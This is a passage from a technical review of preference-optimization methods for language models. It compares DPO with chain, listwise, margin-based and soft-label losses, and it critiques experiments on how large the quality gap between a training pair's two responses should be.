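where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the probability ratios inside the two implicit rewards. This is the DPO loss on the original pair with half the $\beta$, counted twice. Since $\beta$ controls the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the chain partly amounts to permission to drift further. A fair experiment on middle responses therefore has to include a run on the original pairs with $\beta$ halved and the loss doubled. Otherwise, a gain could just mean that $\beta$ was too high to begin with.

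The middle response won't always stay halfway. Suppose the upper pair is harder to learn, and the implicit rewards are 2, 1.8 and 0. Then $a$ is 0.450 and $b$ is 0.142, so training pushes the middle response down with a weight of 0.308. For any fixed rewards at the two ends, the chain's loss is lowest when the middle response is exactly halfway between them, so training always pushes it toward that point. Halving $\beta$ can't reproduce this effect. But nothing about the responses justifies equal spacing. If the corrected year is worth 3 and the extra phrase 1, the middle response should be three quarters of the way up, but training on two binary labels pulls it back toward the halfway point.

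### Whether two steps carry more information than one

It's tempting to assume that two fine comparisons must teach more than one coarse one. Fisher information gives a way to check, because it measures how precisely a set of labels can pin down an unknown quantity. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature multiplied by an unknown weight, whose true value is 1. If two responses differ by $d$ in that feature and annotators pick the better one with probability $p$, one label provides information

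$$I=d^2\,p(1-p).$$

The factor $d^2$ grows with the gap, since a wider gap makes the choice more sensitive to the weight, while $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the choice becomes more predictable.

For one comparison with a gap of 2, $p$ is 0.88 and the information is 0.42. For two comparisons with a gap of 1 each, $p$ is 0.73 and the total information is 0.39. The single comparison is slightly more informative and takes one label instead of two. Splitting becomes more informative when the whole gap is a little over 2. With a gap of 4, annotators almost never pick the worse response, so one comparison provides only 0.28, while two comparisons with gaps of 2 provide 0.84.

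Splitting a comparison helps more when the responses differ in two features. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights on accuracy and detail, and suppose the preferred response is one unit better in both. The probability of choosing it is $\sigma(\theta_1+\theta_2)$, so such comparisons can determine only the sum of the weights, however many there are, and weights of 3 and 1 fit as well as weights of 1 and 3. Suppose a middle response has the right year but no extra phrase. Its comparison with the rejected response depends only on $\theta_1$, and its comparison with the preferred response depends only on $\theta_2$, so both weights can be estimated from annotators' choices. The advantage is smaller in a large dataset, because pairs for other prompts mix accuracy and detail in different proportions, which also helps to separate the two weights.

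All of this assumes that a person compares the responses and could choose either one. In the one-feature example, annotators pick the worse response in 27% of the narrow comparisons, and that frequency indicates the size of the weight. In a synthetic chain, the generator fixes the labels and they never reverse, so they don't measure how much people care about the difference between responses.

The generated labels can add a direction for each step. The original label could have come from annotators who cared a lot about the year and mildly disliked the extra phrase, but the chain rules this out by labelling the phrase an improvement. If that label is right, the model has learned something that the original pair didn't contain. If annotators found the phrase annoying, the chain has added an error to a correct label.

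### Losses that rank the whole list

Instead of splitting a chain into pairs, a trainer can use a loss that scores the complete order. The standard choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which imagines an annotator picking the best of the three responses and then the better of the remaining two:

$$P(y_w\succ y_m\succ y_l)=\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_m}+e^{r_l}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_m}}{e^{r_m}+e^{r_l}}.$$

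With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can replace $r$ with implicit rewards, as in DPO, and train on the negative logarithm of this probability.

Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), an early method of this type, compares the best response with all the others, then the second best with all those below it, and so on down the list, as described in *Multi-Response Preference Optimization with Augmented Ranking Dataset* (Gwon, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). It also trains the model to imitate the top response. LiPO, another listwise method, weights each pair by how much swapping the two responses would damage the ranking, an idea borrowed from search engines. This weighting requires a score for each response, while PRO needs only their order.

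The chain loss multiplies the Bradley-Terry probabilities of neighbouring pairs. This product makes sense as the probability of two separate verdicts, but not as the probability of a ranking, because the probabilities of all possible rankings must add up to 1. When all three rewards are equal, the product is 1/4 for each of the six possible orders, which adds up to 1.5. Plackett-Luce gives each order 1/6.

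Gwon and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative called Multi-DPO. They start from neighbouring pairs and approximate the loss in a way that makes every response cancel except the best and the worst. To bring the others back, they add up the comparisons between all pairs, which leaves the response in position $i$ of $n$ with a net weight of $n-2i+1$. The final loss puts the weighted sum inside a single logistic function:

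$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Multi-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{n-2i+1}{n-1}\,\hat r_i\Big).$$

Multi-DPO weights four responses 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. For three, the weights are 1, 0 and −1, so the middle response drops out and Multi-DPO has no advantage over plain DPO on the two ends. Multi-DPO approximates $\log(1+e^z)$ as $z$, where $z$ is the margin by which the model's rewards put a pair in the wrong order. The approximation works while the model is badly wrong but fails once the model ranks the pair correctly, which is when training on the whole chain begins to differ from training on its ends alone.

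The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes the log-probabilities of the preferred, middle and dispreferred responses, in that order. Values are multiples of $\beta$.

| Loss | First step | At implicit rewards 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair, or Multi-DPO | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 0.12, 0, −0.12 |
| Neighbouring pairs | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 0.27, 0, −0.27 |
| All three pairs | 1.00, 0, −1.00 | 0.39, 0, −0.39 |
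| Plackett-Luce | 0.67, 0.17, −0.83 | 0.33, 0.02, −0.36 |

Plackett-Luce is the only loss that moves the middle response in these two situations, and it moves it slightly upwards. The losses differ more in how strongly they push the top and bottom responses, which a trainer could also change with $\beta$ or the learning rate.

### AMP's multi-level loss

AMP, the method that ranks image descriptions by the size of the model that wrote them, trains on every pair in a chain of $K$ levels. Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes began to repeat words or phrases even though the loss was falling normally. The probabilities of the better and worse responses were both dropping, and the worse ones were simply dropping faster. To counter this likelihood displacement, they added a term that directly raises the probability of the best response, $y_0$. The signs and brackets in the printed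 formula are inconsistent, but a version that fits their description is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AMP}}=-\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)-(K-1)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}.$$

The extra term leaves out the middle responses, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate mediocre text.

If this reading is right, the extra term has a large effect because it isn't multiplied by $\beta$. At the first step, the comparisons push the best response up by $\beta(K-1)/2$ in total, and the extra term pushes it up by $K-1$. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the extra term is 20 times as strong as the comparisons. Early in training, AMP would therefore mostly train the model to imitate the reference answer.

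AMP directly compares training on a chain of responses with training on only its two ends. In the table, S is the reference response, and A, B and C are model responses from best to worst. The results are from MMHal-Bench, where a higher score and a lower hallucination rate are better.

| Training pairs | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| S over B | 2.50 | 50% |
| S over A | 2.61 | 51% |
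| S over A, A over B | 2.68 | 43% |
| The same, plus S over B | 2.79 | 44% |
| S over A, A over B, B over C | 2.85 | 40% |
| All six pairs of S, A, B and C | 3.17 | 35% |

On MMHal-Bench, the model trained on the chain through A hallucinated in 43% of answers, compared with 50% for the model trained on the chain's ends alone. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the difference is about seven answers. On the team's own benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the model trained on the chain also scored higher (3.69 versus 3.56), but only one of the two measures of hallucination improved. It fell from 28% to 22%, while the other rose from 28% to 29%.

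None of these runs trains on only the two end responses with half the $\beta$, and the chain's extra pair also doubles the number of updates. The middle responses may have helped, but longer training with a weaker constraint from $\beta$ would explain the result equally well.

Adding comparisons between distant levels made little difference with three responses, but with four it lowered the hallucination rate from 40% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of bad examples that the best response, S, is compared with. However, the formula includes the extra term once for every comparison involving S, so going from neighbouring pairs to all pairs in a four-level chain would triple the imitation of S. More imitation of a good reference answer might be enough to reduce hallucination.

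### Using a score instead of a new text

The losses described so far need at least three responses to the same prompt. To show the model how much better one response is than another, a score for each of the two existing responses may be enough. One way to use the scores is to multiply each pair's loss by a grade, as Wang and colleagues did for their reward model. Another is to change how far apart the implicit rewards of the two responses have to be.

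Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a margin inside the DPO loss. Their method, ODPO, uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\log\big(s_w-s_l\big),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the two responses and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the margin. The main experiments use $\alpha=1$. The implicit reward of the preferred response then has to exceed the other by more than $\Delta$ before the loss falls below the level at which ordinary DPO starts.

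Because ODPO sets the margin using the logarithm of the score gap, a gap of 1 gives no margin and a smaller gap gives a negative one. At the first training step, a pair with gap $g$ gets a weight of $g/(1+g)$, which is 0.8 for a gap of 4, 0.5 for a gap of 1 and 0.09 for a gap of 0.1. ODPO therefore works partly by giving little weight to pairs with nearly equal scores. The weight also depends on the units of the score, so dividing every score on a ten-point scale by ten would make most margins negative.

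When the middle response scores 3 points above the worst response and 1 point below the best, ODPO initially gives the lower pair a weight of 0.75 and the upper pair a weight of 0.5. The two pairs' effects on the middle response no longer cancel, so training pushes it up with a net weight of 0.25. Neither the original pair nor a chain of binary labels can do this at the first step. However, Amini and colleagues didn't test chains.

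"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and compared methods by how positive the reviews were and how far the model had drifted from its starting point. It ran each method with many values of $\beta$ and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both measures. ODPO produced all of these runs with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500, and 100% with 10,000. The sweep over $\beta$ rules out the explanation that ODPO merely behaves like DPO with another $\beta$.

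In a second task, reducing toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. DPO nearly matched ODPO with 10,000 pairs. The gains were smaller on summaries of Reddit posts, where the margins came from human grades on a seven-point scale. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons against DPO at five levels of sampling randomness, with 100 test prompts at each.

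A soft label sets a finishing point for the gap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, take the score gap $m$ and convert it into a target probability $p=\sigma(\gamma m)$, where $\gamma$ is a scale that they tune on held-out data. Their method, MMPO, replaces the certain label of DPO with this target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMPO}}=-p\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)-(1-p)\log\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w).$$

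The weight on the pair is now $p-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$. It reaches zero when the implicit gap equals $\gamma m$. Above that, the weight is negative and training narrows the gap. Under DPO the weight never reaches zero, so the gap can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

Soft labels also remove the hidden change in $\beta$. With $\gamma=1$ and the Eiffel Tower gaps of 3 and 1, the chain's two targets put the ends 4 apart, the same distance as the original pair's target, so the chain no longer requires more drift than the pair. It only adds a position for the middle response, three quarters of the way up instead of halfway. Comparing MMPO on a chain with MMPO on its ends would therefore isolate the value of the extra text much better than the same comparison with DPO.

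Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on ordinary pairs from UltraFeedback and from SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers in which the score is the number of upvotes minus downvotes. These are the MT-Bench scores, out of ten, for Gemma-7B:

| Training | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting model) | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO without equal-score pairs | 6.93 | – |
| DPO with the best filter for close pairs | 7.07 | 7.08 |
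| DPO with the same soft label for every pair | 7.12 | – |
| MMPO | 7.53 | 7.23 |

On SHP, DPO made the model worse and MMPO improved it, but discarding close pairs gave most of the same benefit. On UltraFeedback, MMPO leads DPO by only 0.13 points. That lead doesn't mean much, because removing the 6% of pairs with equal scores changed the result by 0.47 points, which is hard to explain except as noise between runs. The uniform soft label did worse than plain DPO, which at least suggests that softening labels isn't enough and that the size of the gap matters.

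MMPO also seems to resist overtraining. During the third pass through UltraFeedback, DPO's implicit gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's gaps stayed moderate and its score rose.

For data without scores, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the quality gap from embedding similarity, assuming that very similar responses must be close in quality. That assumption may be reasonable for independently written responses, but not for a chain of small edits, because embeddings may not reflect the corrections that matter.

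### Weighting pairs by level

M-DPO keeps DPO's binary labels but gives more weight to pairs from distant levels. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) introduced it in *GFRIEND* to train a judge model from only 3,000 preference pairs. For each pair, they sampled several written judgements of which response was better and sorted them into four levels. A judgement was "accept" if it matched the human label and "reject" if it didn't. It was also "strong" if the model had produced it with low perplexity and "weak" otherwise.

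With the four levels numbered 2, 1, −1 and −2, the weight on a pair is

$$w=\log\big(1+e^{\alpha|g_+-g_-|}\big),$$

where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the levels of the two judgements. At $\alpha=1$ a strong accept paired with a strong reject gets a weight of 4.0, and a weak accept paired with a weak reject gets 2.1.

M-DPO has intermediate levels, but unlike a chain, it only pairs accepted judgements with rejected ones, so it never compares a strong accept with a weak one. The levels also grade the model's confidence in its judgements, and a model can be confident for bad reasons.

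Reported accuracy was 66.2% with ordinary DPO and 83.9% with M-DPO. That 17.7-point gain is surprisingly large for weights that differ by a factor of less than two, especially since DPO on the same judgements did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model, which scored 68.5%. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Training the model to aim for a score

DPO lowers the probability of a dispreferred response even if that response is good. A middle response has this problem because it is the dispreferred response in the upper pair. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses with scores of 9 and 8. If these are the only data, the best solution under DPO always produces the first response and never the second.

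Their remedy is to put the desired score in the prompt. Each pair appears twice in the training data. The first response is preferred when the prompt specifies a score of 9, and the second is preferred when it specifies a score of 8. Ordinary DPO then runs on the doubled dataset. When the model is in use, the prompt always specifies the maximum score of 10. They hope that by learning what separates an 8 from a 9, the model can extrapolate to a 10, even though such responses are rare or absent in the training data.

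This method needs scores but no new responses. Training with it on UltraFeedback raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.9% to 31.2%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary DPO. Gemma-2-9B's win rate rose from 49.2% to 59.3%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary DPO.

Because the method doubles the number of pairs, the researchers also applied it to only half of the prompts, to keep the dataset at its original size. The win rate was still 29.6% for Qwen and 53.1% for Gemma. When they told the ordinary DPO model to write a response of score 10, Qwen's win rate rose only to 24.4%. Asking the reward-conditioned model for a score of 8 instead of 10 lowered its win rate to 28.7%, and asking for a 6 lowered it to 25.6%, so the model had learned to connect the number with quality.

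On test prompts, DPO substantially lowered the log-probability of dispreferred responses that scored 5 or more, which is the problem that motivated the method. Reward-conditioned training lowered it only slightly. Part of the difference arises because reward-conditioned training makes every dispreferred response the preferred one in half of its comparisons.

The method can also use a middle response. Suppose the preferred, middle and dispreferred responses have scores of 9, 7 and 4. When the prompt asks for a 7, the middle response ranks first, and the preferred response ranks second because 9 is closer to 7 than 4 is. Training therefore favours each response, including the middle one, when the prompt asks for its score. Accurate scores matter more here than in a chain, which needs only the right order. If a middle response were wrongly scored 9, the model would learn the wrong standard for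 a 9.

Limiting the implicit reward gap between two responses can also protect a good dispreferred response. Reward-aware Preference Optimization, which Zhang and colleagues mention and which comes from the technical report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 model, trains this gap to approximate the gap in external scores. MMPO has a similar effect, because it stops pushing against a response rated 8 once the model ranks it a little below the one rated 9. These rating-gap methods need two responses and their scores.

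### Good, normal and bad

Scores and margins describe differences, but a label can also say where a response stands on an absolute scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses such labels to train reward models. Instead of one number per response, the model produces a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, which it reads off from the probabilities of the digits as the next token. The probability that the preferred response wins is the chance that its rating is higher when one draws a rating for each response:

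$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_w(s)\sum_{s'<s}p_l(s').$$

Training on ordinary preference pairs maximises this probability. If the responses also have labels, the loss concentrates their ratings in the matching range (1 to 3 for "bad", 4 to 6 for "normal" and 7 to 9 for "good"). When the two labels differ, a strict version of this rule stops distinguishing between ratings inside a range, so for a good response paired with a bad one, it treats a 7 the same as a 9. The final method widens the permitted region so that the loss still rewards moving the two ratings further apart.

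A middle response fits this scheme well. Labelled "normal", it helps fix the centre of the scale, and it doesn't have to share a prompt with a better and a worse response. The method can also mix labelled pairs with pairs that have no level labels. It requires no new text, but someone has to assign the levels, and telling an editor to improve a text doesn't show whether the result is normal or good.

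The level labels improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four model sizes on one benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong. On RewardBench, accuracy fell at all four sizes, by up to 2.4 points. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the labels, which an AI model produced with light human correction.

The results were more consistent for role-play, where the labels required finer manual work. After training on 31,000 labelled role-play examples and as many unlabelled general ones, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an overall accuracy of 70.2%. It reached 68.1% without the level labels, and a Bradley-Terry reward model with margins reached 67.9%. The 2.3-point gain over margins is interesting but not large, considering that margins are much simpler to add.

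### Several responses at the same level

*RIMS* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using several preferred and several dispreferred responses per prompt instead of a chain. The small model writes the preferred responses with the true answer in its prompt, and the method keeps only those that reach that answer. The same model writes the dispreferred responses without seeing the answer. Some of these may be correct, because the paper describes no filter to remove correct ones.

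An earlier method, RoseRAG, picks the preferred response that the model finds least likely and the dispreferred one that it finds most likely, and discards the rest. RIMS blends each group with a smooth version of the same choice. For the dispreferred group it computes

$$\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_l\mid x)=\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_l^i\mid x)^{\tau},$$

and for the preferred group it uses the mirror image, which emphasises the least likely responses. The pooled values then go into DPO as if they belonged to a single pair. A large $\tau$ reproduces the hard choice, and a small one spreads the gradient evenly over the group. The pooling uses the model's current probabilities, so the emphasis shifts as training proceeds.

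With Qwen2.5-1.5B, RIMS answered 52.6% of questions correctly on a benchmark that requires combining several documents, compared with 45.4% for RoseRAG. The gain was 1.4 to 2.6 points on the other three benchmarks, and 0 to 3.4 points with Gemma-2-2B. Giving every response in a group equal weight did almost as well on the first benchmark, reaching 50.6% with four responses per group, compared with 52.4% for RIMS, a difference of nine questions out of 500. Larger groups lowered accuracy on the benchmark where the team varied group size.

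RIMS needs new text and a way to check answers, but it does not need graded scores. It has no separate group for a middle response, which would have to go into either the group that training makes more probable or the group that it makes less probable.

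## How large the quality gap should be

A middle response replaces one wide quality gap with two narrower ones. That is worth the trouble only if narrower pairs teach the model something that wide ones don't. Several groups have trained models on pairs with gaps of different sizes, but nearly all of them selected existing responses instead of writing new ones, so their results are indirect evidence about synthetic middle responses. (The experiment on span-level feedback did use synthetic steps, and found no clear difference between single steps and the whole jump.)

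### Changing one end of the pair

Pan and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment, changing one response in each pair while holding the other fixed. For each prompt, they ranked five responses with a reward model. They ran DPO on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned model with no preference training. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a smaller public dataset. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before DPO.

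| Preferred | Dispreferred | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, using the second-best response instead of the worst as the dispreferred response lowered the score by 2.9 points, while using the second-worst instead of the best as the preferred response lowered it by 10.7 points.

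Three of these rows form a chain with the medium response in the middle. The original pair reached 36.5%, the upper pair 34.2% and the lower pair 26.7%, so neither pair with the medium response did as well as the original. Pan and colleagues didn't train on the upper and lower pairs together, and that combination might still beat the original pair.

Wide gaps usually come with better preferred responses, so their effects are easy to confuse. Pan and colleagues separated them by building datasets with identical preferred responses and different dispreferred ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 on the reward model's scale raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. With a weaker set of preferred responses, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap nearly constant raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

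They also offer a theoretical reason. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the preferred responses come from and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the dispreferred ones. If the two responses to a prompt are independent, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$ and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the trained model reproduces the preferred responses, so their quality limits its own. Making the dispreferred responses worse mostly changes $\pi_l$ for texts that are very unlikely under $\pi_w$, where the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is already close to zero. The formula assumes that the two responses are independent, so it doesn't cover a middle response that an editor made from the dispreferred one.

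### Seven quality levels from one model

The usual method is to sample a few responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the number of samples, all drawn from the model they were training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though more samples should produce better preferred responses.

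To find out why, they sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They kept seven responses per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and the ones closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven levels can be paired in 21 ways, and they trained four models on each pairing, for a total of 84 DPO runs.

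In most cases, the best pair had a preferred response two standard deviations above the mean and a dispreferred one two below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a 48.2% win rate with these pairs, compared with 34.6% when the dispreferred response was one standard deviation above the mean.

They repeated 11 of the combinations with 400 samples per prompt, again with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Dispreferred response | Highest-scoring response preferred | Response 2 SD above mean preferred |
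|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above mean | 28.4% | – |

A wide range of quality gaps gives near-optimal results. When the highest-scoring response was preferred, choosing a dispreferred response anywhere from the mean score to two standard deviations below the mean changed the result by less than a point. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier study that similarly found that pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

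Using an average response as the dispreferred one gave a win rate of 48.2%, compared with 42.0% for the worst response, which is encouraging for the upper pair of a chain. The results for the lower pair are discouraging. When the dispreferred response was fixed at two standard deviations below the mean, the win rate rose with the score of the preferred response, so using an average response as the preferred one gives a weaker model.

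Extreme pairs may do harm because the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is often broken in some obvious way, which the model quickly learns to recognise without learning anything it needed. The training curves fit this explanation. Of six datasets with the highest-scoring response preferred, the one with the lowest-scoring response dispreferred reached the lowest training loss. Xiao and colleagues instead argue that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples, and that the DPO loss flattens out when the gap is large, which leaves little to learn. This explanation is less likely because the scores come from the reward model, while the DPO loss uses the implicit rewards.

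The practical gain may be modest. Xiao and colleagues got 49.1% with 400 samples, compared with 45.2% for ordinary DPO with five samples. But the SimPO paper had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO on the same model, only 0.9 points below the 400-sample result.

### Moderate gaps and high scores

*AIR* started from the same Tulu model as Pan and colleagues but reached a different conclusion about wide gaps. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored responses from 17 models on a scale from 0 to 9, and *AIR* trained on 30,000 pairs with a gap of 1 (narrow), 2 or 3 (moderate), or at least 4 (wide). Averaged over six benchmarks, moderate gaps beat narrow ones by 1.3 points and wide ones by 5.4. On Arena-Hard, moderate gaps beat wide ones by 11.8 points but narrow ones by only 0.2. The order was the same when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the responses.

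The source of the responses could explain some of the damage from wide gaps. One of the 17 models, Phi-3-mini, scored an average of 3.6, while every other model averaged at least 5.4. Pairs with a gap of 4 or more therefore probably contain a lot of Phi-3-mini's text, and a model trained on them can learn to avoid Phi-3-mini's habits without learning much about quality.

The absolute quality of the responses mattered more than the gap between them. With the same mix of gaps, training on pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.4 points higher on average than training on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. When the team added its improvements one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs, moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points and higher-scoring responses raised it by another 1.36.

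Suppose the preferred, middle and dispreferred responses score 9, 7 and 5. By these findings, the original gap of 4 is too wide and the upper pair is close to ideal. The lower pair has a good gap, but its preferred response scores only 7. If the original scores were 8 and 6 instead, the gap would already be fine, and adding a middle response would split it into two narrow ones.

*AIR* also tested a dataset in which every preferred response came from other models and every dispreferred response came from the Tulu model itself. Training on it gave an average of 15.9 over three benchmarks, slightly below the untrained model's 16.9. Mixing the sources on both sides raised the average to 29.4. In the first case, the model probably learned to recognise the source of a response. A chain offers some protection, because a middle response from a separate editor is preferred in one pair and dispreferred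 in the other. That protection disappears if the trainer keeps only one of the two pairs.

### The case for wide gaps

The main case for wide gaps is the *Olmo 3* recipe, whose developers deliberately chose weak dispreferred responses for the sake of contrast.

Pan and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this. In one experiment, they kept the preferred responses fixed and sampled the dispreferred ones from the model as it trained. On UltraFeedback this gave a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation of the preferred responses, so the contrast with dispreferred responses added little.

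The starting models may explain the difference. The Tulu model began at 12.7%, and the preferred responses were far better than its own, so it could improve a lot by imitating them. The Olmo model had already trained on a lot of good reasoning text. If this is right, the gap matters more once the model is close to the level of the preferred responses.

*Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion* (2024), an older paper that introduced a method called WRPO for combining the strengths of several models, also reported that training against fairly good responses hurt. This is evidence against using the upper pair of a chain, where training pushes the middle response down. Xiao and colleagues' table suggests that the harm starts above the mean, since training against a response at the mean was harmless but training against one a standard deviation higher was not.

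### Gaps in the implicit reward

All of these studies measured gaps with an outside score or assumed them from model size. One can also use the implicit reward, which shows how strongly a model already favours one response over the other. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gap and discarded the rest. They computed the gaps with a Llama-3 model that had already been through preference training, then trained the Tulu model on the selected pairs. These are its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

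| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The gains over random selection are 0.9 to 1.3 points, roughly the sampling error on 805 prompts, although all four comparisons show a gain. The selection can also reduce a reward model's accuracy. A model trained on the selected Skywork pairs got 61% of RewardBench's reasoning comparisons right, compared with 84% for one trained on the full dataset.

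Qi and colleagues argue that close pairs are valuable because they produce large gradients. But the gaps come from a different model, and every pair starts with the same weight in the model about to be trained. Gradient size also depends on how differently the two responses would change the model's parameters, and similar responses tend to change them in similar ways.

The method selects the pairs with the lowest signed gap, which aren't necessarily the closest in quality. The gap is negative when the selecting model ranks a pair in the opposite order to the label, so a pair with a gap of −3 is chosen before one with a gap of 0.1. If the selecting model disagrees with at least 10% of the labels, the chosen 10% consists entirely of such negative-gap pairs. This is plausible because an independent reward model often disagreed with the labels in popular datasets. The experiment may therefore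 be about pairs where a well-trained model disagrees with the label, instead of pairs that are nearly equal.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, looked for useful pairs more directly, by estimating how training on one pair affects the others. The influence of a pair $d$ is

$$I(d)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(d),$$

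where $\ell(d)$ is the loss on that pair and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on a held-out validation set. It is positive when a training step on $d$ would also reduce the validation loss.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, split the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. The low-influence third made the models worse at ranking a separate set of test pairs. With the high-influence third, the test loss fell and then rose, while the average implicit gap kept growing. They interpret this as overfitting, with a few pairs gaining very large gaps while the gaps for many others shrink. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. They therefore use a truncated influence function that keeps pairs of medium influence and drops the rest.

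A pair with medium influence doesn't necessarily have a medium quality gap, but influence did rise with the implicit gap, with a correlation of 0.67 for the Llama model. If large gradients made pairs useful, one would expect influence to fall as the gap grew. A large training step can go in an unhelpful direction, and often will for mislabelled pairs.

Computing influence took about ten hours for those 5,000 pairs with the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues use two cheaper measures and keep the pairs that are in the middle range on both. One is the implicit gap. The other is the difference between the current model's loss on the pair and that of a copy trained on the validation set. Llama-3.1-8B then beat its own starting point in 87% of AlpacaEval comparisons after training on 64% of the data. The figure was 78% with all the data and 61% with only the discarded pairs. (They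 tuned the cut-offs, which may have contributed to the gain.)

This contradicts Qi and colleagues, because one method picks the pairs with the lowest implicit gaps first and the other discards them. The two methods also measure the gap in different models. Zhang and colleagues use the model they are training, after a short warm-up, and argue that the same pair can help one model and harm another.

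### What to do with close pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three groups of 5,000 pairs, and results got steadily worse as the gap narrowed. They attribute this to likelihood displacement.

Their remedy, difficulty-aware MixDPO (another method has the same short name), keeps close pairs but changes what the model learns from them:

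$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}}=-(1-z)\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)-\frac{z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response, and $z$ is 1 if the ratings differ by less than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Training starts with DPO on the pairs with wider rating gaps, from widest to narrowest. It ends with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, about 12% of the dataset.

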